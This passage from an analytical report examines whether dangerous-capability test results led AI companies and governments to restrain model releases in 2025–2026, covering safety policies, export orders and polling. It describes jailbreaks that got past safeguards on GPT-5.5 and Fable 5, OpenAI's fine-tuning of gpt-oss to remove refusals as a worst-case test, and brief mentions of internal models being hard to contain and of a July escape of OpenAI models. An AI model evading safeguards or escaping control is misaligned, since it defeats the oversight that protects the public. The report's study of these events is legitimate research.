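Release decisions are more direct evidence than the older cases, because an AI company usually publishes its test results together with its decision and some of its reasons. Since May 2025, the restraint in these decisions has ranged from adding safeguards to slowing training. In that period, OpenAI also privately trained a copy of a model to be as harmful as possible before it let anyone download the original.

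| Date | Model | Strictest limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Added safeguards | Anthropic was still improving them in 2026 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Added safeguards | OpenAI gave Astra the same rating in 2026 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Refusal training | Until a user retrains the model |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access | Nine weeks for most uses, longer for hacking |
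| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Slowed training | Two weeks, longer for some larger runs |
| 2026 | An unnamed Anthropic model | Slowed training | Not published |

### Precautions against biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy at the time sorted protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Opus 4 was the first model to get level 3. The threshold for that level was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

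According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for such weapons, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some of the outside experts who tested it thought it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. But these findings did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the new protections, and that it might remove them if the model didn't.

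Anthropic's safeguards were the mildest form of restraint. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways past the classifiers. To make the model harder to steal, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its secure computers. The classifiers needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests, though vetted customers could get exemptions.

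There is fairly good evidence that testing led Anthropic to apply level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Before the test results came in, the company's rules already required those safeguards for any model it hadn't yet found to be safely below the capability threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, improved less on the weapons tests, and Anthropic judged that it didn't approach the threshold.

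But Anthropic had already decided, after testing Sonnet 3.7, to put the stronger protections on its next top model whether or not that model needed them, so Opus 4's own scores probably weren't the deciding factor. The trend in earlier results led the company to start early, which gave it time to build the classifiers.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the launch, it dropped the requirement that level 3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders or by anyone inside the company working under pressure from a state. The earlier wording had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment around the time of the launch.

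The difference in test results explains why Anthropic treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. No law required the protections, and a company might accept a burden this small just to look careful, but that motive doesn't explain the different treatment.

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry, having placed its earlier model o3 below that level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

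Under OpenAI's rule, a High rating delays a launch only if the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent to customers in July, so the rating changed the conditions of release but didn't prevent it. The rule was three months old, so the result probably mattered. It is harder to say how much the company gave up, because OpenAI would have wanted some protections anyway on a product that acts on the web.

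### A model that OpenAI tried to make dangerous

Safeguards like these depend on the company running the model on its own computers. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can download them and train the model to stop refusing. In August 2025, weeks after the High rating for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss.

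Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained the larger of the two models further to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve, because testing only the version meant for release would have revealed little about what others could turn it into. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. One of the resulting versions almost never refused a request. The team trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and OpenAI didn't release any of them. The team compared the results with those of o3, which people could use only through OpenAI, and of three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

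In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other tests. It scored above human experts on long written questions about making biological threats but below them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

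The extra training helped much less with hacking. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, and on simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety group concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

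This test was more demanding than most because it was designed to find the worst case and could have done so. Some of its flaws made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival models than it was. OpenAI didn't give those models the same harmful training, so their worst case was probably higher than their scores suggest. Other flaws had the opposite effect. The training sets were fairly small and the scaffolds simple, so a later attacker might get more out of the same weights, which OpenAI can't recall. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology texts in the original training data to create a protection that would survive retraining, but the model did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

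Comparing a new model with what is already public also misses risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model scores 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the best open model has gained 40 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

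OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish an open model. The three open models it used for comparison all came from Chinese companies, and developers could already build on them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done if the retrained model had reached High. Its framework would have required safeguards that can't be maintained on open weights, so following it would have meant holding the model back. Companies can delay publishing weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with one of its models. Because gpt-oss passed, its release is consistent both with OpenAI taking the test seriously and with it wanting a good reason to do what it already planned.

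### Nine weeks of restricted access

Anthropic gave up more with its decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than it had with the protections on Opus 4. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, and for the first time Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. Staff began using it on 24 February. In testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, without human help.

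Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of these flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of a machine.

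Anthropic announced on 7 April that it wouldn't make the model generally available. It gave access for defensive security work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

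The company said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this decision. It had assessed four dangers under that policy: help with known weapons, help with new kinds of weapons, sabotage by the model itself, and the automation of research. These didn't include hacking ability, which was the reason the company kept the model from the public. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and it thought the risk from new kinds of weapons would be low even after a general release.

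The footnote strengthens the case that the test results caused the restraint, since Anthropic accepted a limit that its own rules did not require. Anthropic could therefore also have lifted the limit at any time without breaking a rule.

On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was comparable to Mythos on the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that on the hardest standalone hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. The simulated network had no active defenders.

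The institute's testers took six hours to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

Mythos may have been further ahead than those scores suggest. AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally able models could easily score 6 and 3 by chance, but the second result makes a real lead more likely.

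Holding back one company's model therefore gave defenders only a few weeks in which nothing comparable was on sale. Defenders had a little longer than that, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. A few extra weeks can help with patching known flaws, but they are much less useful to a hospital or a water company that takes months to update its systems.

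Anthropic kept its limits in place for a time after GPT-5.5 caught up. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes how, in early June, it invited another 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. A general release followed on 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 automatically passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

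Anthropic had now loosened its restraint for most users, from limiting access to adding safeguards. Only selected defenders kept access to the full hacking ability, though a government order that June made Anthropic temporarily withdraw both models. In October the company opened a three-tier programme through which security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview throughout the nine weeks. In the risk report it published alongside the model, the company says staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and other agentic work. Keeping the model from the public therefore did little to slow Anthropic's own research, and it widened the gap between the models available to its staff and those available to everyone else.

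The Decoder suggests that a shortage of computing power might explain the slow release better than caution does. Prices give this some support. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's credits ran out. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. A company short of computing power might well wait for a model that was cheaper to run. But Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on safeguards, and it released the public model with them. A shortage also can't explain why Fable 5 users couldn't get Mythos 5's hacking abilities, since both ran on the same underlying model.

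Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and notes that two months later the company released a version of the model that was supposedly too dangerous. Anthropic may also have feared being blamed or sued if criminals used its product to break into a bank. The test results could still have mattered if Anthropic had these motives, because the flaws the model found gave Anthropic more to publicize and more reason to fear blame.

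### Rules that changed as results came in

The Mythos decision was Anthropic's first under a new version of its policy. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy's central promise was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its published safety goals are no longer hard commitments, though Anthropic promises to grade its own progress towards them and to report regularly on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some circumstances.

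In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave test results as one of its reasons. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that its uncertainty made its case weak.

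Other reasons included slow government action and the possibility that one company would be unable to build the strongest protections by itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

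In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was replacing firm barriers to release with arguments that the company itself found reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic back away from its promise openly rather than quietly break it later.

Anthropic says its old policy did make it build better safeguards, and that the burden was reasonable. So the thresholds worked while compliance was easy, but the company withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it required a major sacrifice. This is a serious problem for the hope that thresholds set in advance will turn test results into restraint. Anthropic replies that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but it is an argument against pausing unless others do too, and it would apply however clear the test results were.

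Anthropic still held back Mythos Preview within weeks of adopting the weaker rules, but under those rules the decision depended more on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

Smaller revisions also came close to important decisions. The dates below come from the change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps for its policy.

| Revision | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Opus 4, eight days later |
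| 24 February 2026 | The company replaced its promise to pause | Staff began using Mythos Preview the same day |
| 2 April 2026 | The company clarified its threshold for automated research | Mythos Preview announcement, five days later |
| 26 May 2026 | The company revised its threshold for new kinds of weapons | Fable 5, two weeks later |

In the April revision, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress refers to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not to the productivity of its researchers. A model could therefore double the researchers' output without crossing the threshold, because they may still have to wait for computing power.

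In May Anthropic changed a threshold that one of its models had arguably already crossed. It had admitted in April that, on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to expert teams trying to develop new weapons. It said the wording didn't match the danger it had in mind, which was help comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. A threshold that many ordinary models cross isn't much use, so there was a good reason to rewrite it. But when the company that wants to release the model also rewrites the threshold, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the change fixes the threshold or weakens it.

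The timing isn't strong evidence of bad faith. Anthropic published eight versions of the policy in less than three years while releasing new models often, so some revisions were bound to fall shortly before a launch. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

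OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

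The requirement to announce an adjustment is the most useful of these conditions, because it lets outsiders see when a rival's behaviour has weakened a rule. The condition about overall risk is easier to satisfy once a dangerous ability is public, because a second company can then argue that its own release adds little. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little to existing open models, though it didn't need the clause to release gpt-oss because it had judged the model to be below its High capability threshold. If several companies had such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules for all of them.

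### Doubts about the strongest models

By late 2026 the argument inside the companies had moved from safeguards to whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that these models were far more capable than the public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

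These reports of a debate come mostly from unnamed people, and two dozen sources can't establish how many of their colleagues agree. The reports do suggest that internal tests were alarming people who knew the models well. Some sources also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, so they evidently didn't expect the test results alone to settle the debate.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A slower release is so far only a possibility. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

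Anthropic's point matters because one option under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies permanently. That would count as withholding release, but the companies might give up less than it appears, because they could still use the models for their own research and sell products based on what the models produce. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Withholding its best model would also keep it from competitors, so a company could make the same choice for secrecy or for safety.

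OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in was the only confirmed slowdown in training until Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training for a recent model so that it could improve security. Pre-training is the first large training run. Anthropic didn't say which model this was, how long the delay lasted or whether a test result had prompted it. The company could have had good reason to wait even without a worrying test result, because commercial value, like dangerous capabilities, gives thieves more reason to steal a model.

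## Whether test results move governments and the public

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments to act, and it weakened its safety policy in February 2026 partly because that hadn't happened. Less than four months later, the US government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Governments usually give their reasons in laws, orders and letters, so readers can often check whether officials were responding to a measured capability, an incident or something else. But US officials published very little of the evidence behind their 2026 actions.

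### Two early demonstrations

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, designed drugs with software that proposed molecules and scored them, penalizing toxicity. For a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons, its researchers reversed the penalty so that the software rewarded toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's cutoff, including the nerve agent VX and some that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

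The team didn't make any of the molecules, and the toxicity figures were predictions. The experiment also didn't test whether someone could get the restricted chemicals, equipment and skill needed to make a nerve agent.

A year later, instructors at MIT gave students without a scientific background one hour to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) reports that the students identified four potential pandemic pathogens, ways to synthesise them, and companies that supply DNA without screening orders. The paper also criticises the exercise for having no comparison group that searched the internet instead. Without one, nobody can tell how much the chatbots added to what the students could have found with a search engine.

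*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), the write-up of the exercise, acknowledges that it was a "qualitative classroom exercise" with three groups of three or four people and no detailed records. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so their successes didn't come from the chatbots alone. The instructors published anyway because they found the results worrying enough to justify countermeasures. They thought the risk of publishing was tolerable, since the pathogens the students could have obtained were unlikely to cause a pandemic.

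President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, and directed agencies to study how AI might help people make biological and chemical weapons. It also called for rules on screening DNA orders, which the MIT write-up had recommended. But the order cited neither experiment, and biosecurity specialists had wanted better screening long before chatbots, so the demonstrations probably made an existing worry more vivid. For AI models themselves, the order mostly called for more measurement and did not specify any test result that would block a release. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

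### What existing laws do with a result

Three sets of rules now refer to dangerous-capability testing.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and to reduce serious risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories assess four dangers: offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

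California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives companies a reason to promise less, although they must publish and justify any significant change to the framework.

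New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident.

| | Testing | Disclosure | Does a bad result forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Required | Mainly to regulators | Under the code, if the company judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria |
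| California's SB 53 | As the company's framework promises | Public framework and summaries of results | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | As the company's framework promises | Public framework and summaries of results | No |

Legislators in both states had tried to go further. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The New York legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the changes Governor Hochul negotiated before signing the bill removed it.

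California also offers the clearest sign of test results shaping a law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate advanced AI. Their final report, in June 2025, observed that evidence of AI's contribution to weapons risks had grown since the veto, partly because of what developers had reported about their own models. SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations. Published results therefore reached the people writing the law and helped produce a duty to publish more results, but they did not bring back the ban on release.

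### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and computer security. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

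The order cites only "new national security considerations" and names no model, test result or incident as its reason. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could do. The benchmark supports that account because it covers hacking but not biology or automated research, which fits a response to Mythos better than a response to AI risk in general. The timing also supports it. Anthropic said at the end of June that it had worked with the government on the approach behind the order for the past ten weeks, so that work began about two weeks after the announcement.

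The order is therefore probably the best example of the US government acting on a measured AI capability. But the government responded with more testing and earlier access, and lobbying affected how much access it asked for. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

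The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order builds what a compulsory system would need, a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered model, provides no new money, and could miss important models if developers decline to take part. A voluntary scheme works only while companies expect to gain from joining or suffer from staying out, and ten days later they had a reason to expect that staying out would hurt them.

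### Why the government withdrew two models

The two models, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, were Fable 5, for the public, and the less restricted Mythos 5, for selected defenders. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable, a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

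The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department followed with a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the concern rested on Amazon's jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that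 too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but one outside expert who read Amazon's report agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, and nobody else has published it.

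An outside test did lead to a serious limit on a released product, which weakens the ControlAI adviser's claim that no external evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything. But the example is awkward for supporters of testing. The test concerned Fable's safeguards, and much weaker models could do what it showed the model doing. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and others had helped Anthropic test the same safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and the government raised no objection to the release, according to a source close to Anthropic. Officials acted after the head of a major company phoned them about a finding, so who delivers a result may matter as much as its content.

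Other motives could also explain the order. Three of them have some evidence behind them.

- *The model's underlying ability.* An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If officials already considered the model dangerous, even a small hole in its safeguards could alarm them.
- *Foreign access.* Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, one of them a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.
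- *Hostility to Anthropic.* The company had fought the Pentagon over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

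Concern about foreign access fits the details of the order best. The government also suspended Mythos 5, which selected partners were already using with fewer safeguards. Worry about who those partners were would explain that suspension, but a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards doesn't. The government then restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations first, on 26 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls four days later. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who weren't supposed to have them.

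Fortune (2026) also relays a report by the news site Semafor that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor didn't know what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised the matter with it.

The government has published neither its evaluation nor the factual basis for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted soon after the order that the government hadn't published its text, the reason for it or its legal basis. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and asked whether the department had judged every company's models by the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In August, five senators were still calling the original concern "undisclosed"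 in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing, and staff to work beside government evaluators. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, outsiders could now tell whether they had followed it or overruled it.

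### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

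The link to a measured ability is stronger in OpenAI's case. A source told CNN that officials made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities, and that both they and OpenAI saw it as "on par" with Mythos, according to a report republished by Hiru News. No incident preceded the request, and there is no report of a jailbreak. OpenAI had to wait despite having much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did, which counts against hostility to Anthropic as the full explanation. Still, OpenAI was treated more leniently, since it faced a request before its launch, while Anthropic faced a legal order with penalties after its own launch.

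Officials weren't entirely consistent either. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes it as a rival to Mythos that faced far less political resistance. The government had suspended Mythos 5 even though only selected defenders could use it, so OpenAI's focus on security companies and researchers may not explain the calmer response.

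OpenAI complied but said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from defenders and other users. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model and met with the company. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government then cleared the model for a general launch, which OpenAI set for 9 July. The delay was about two weeks. Neither CAISI's results nor the standard the model had to meet is public, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed a test or whether officials and the company simply reached an agreement.

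### Licensing without published rules

Several observers concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, wrote on 26 June that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and included the administration in that. The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it private. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, listed basic points that outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

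Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues there that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. The order set up government testing, the action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased officials, and OpenAI then accepted a request it was formally free to refuse. In July the administration also began deciding which organisations would get early access to new models, according to CNBC reporting republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases.

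The official may be right about the law, since the June order disclaims any power to require a licence. But a company that has watched a rival lose its best product within hours is likely to feel pressure to comply with a request. The arrangement does create restraint, but it is harder to say whether measurement governs that restraint, because a secret standard leaves officials free to favour one company, respond to a phone call, or change their minds. Heath (2026) had already criticised the June order on similar grounds in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that it rested on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

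There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A public hacking benchmark would show developers what to train on and might help attackers, so a classified one should stay useful for longer. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the threshold, the procedure and a summary of each result. The five senators requested roughly this when they asked how officials would distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can repair, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

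The senators also thought that unpredictable limits would drive customers to Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese laboratory, which roughly doubled after the June suspension. Some of the president's own allies objected to the limits too. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, warned that the country departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A test result that persuades officials to act can thus create opposition to the next restriction, especially if nobody can see the result.

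### What the public worries about

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023, and was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

Nearly all of the rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before Anthropic or OpenAI had published a safety framework. Over the next two years, companies reported increasingly worrying results and Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to a model for the first time, but the figure barely moved. This suggests that most people respond much more to using AI and hearing about it than to capability tests. But Pew's question is about daily life, so someone could become much more worried about AI-assisted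 weapons without changing their answer.

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, 77% that people would use it to cause political chaos, and 61% about how much electricity it needs. Earlier that year, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. They chose the rules by 80% to 9%. Support for safety rules was therefore broad well before Mythos, but these polls can't show whether the events of 2026 increased it.

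The November 2026 midterm elections are a more recent guide. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and AI was a newly prominent issue. Before the vote, the Center for American Progress wrote that people were increasingly expressing their growing distrust of AI as anger at data centres. It thought rules for the most advanced models wouldn't be enough to end that distrust, and it urged Congress to address worries about lost jobs too.

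An issue can be prominent in a campaign without changing many votes, so the result doesn't show how much AI affected the outcome. Neither the polls nor the result is much evidence that capability tests influenced voters. People can notice a lost job, a higher bill or a child's attachment to a chatbot without anyone measuring whether a model can break into a browser.

Test results seem to matter more to officials and legislators than to the public, though incidents compete for their attention. In their August letter, the five senators opened with the July escape of OpenAI's models and told the administration that it "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". A legislator who cites an incident doesn't have to decide whether a proxy task predicts real harm. Still, the senators' main request was for a process to evaluate models, with public standards and a possible role for independent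 experts. They could ask for this only because people had already worked out how to do such evaluations.

Voters' worry about jobs and anger at data centres could help pass a law on something else, such as AI testing. A Congress elected amid these concerns may find it easier to regulate AI in general, and some of the bills already in circulation would require testing before release.

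## Whether published danger tests become targets

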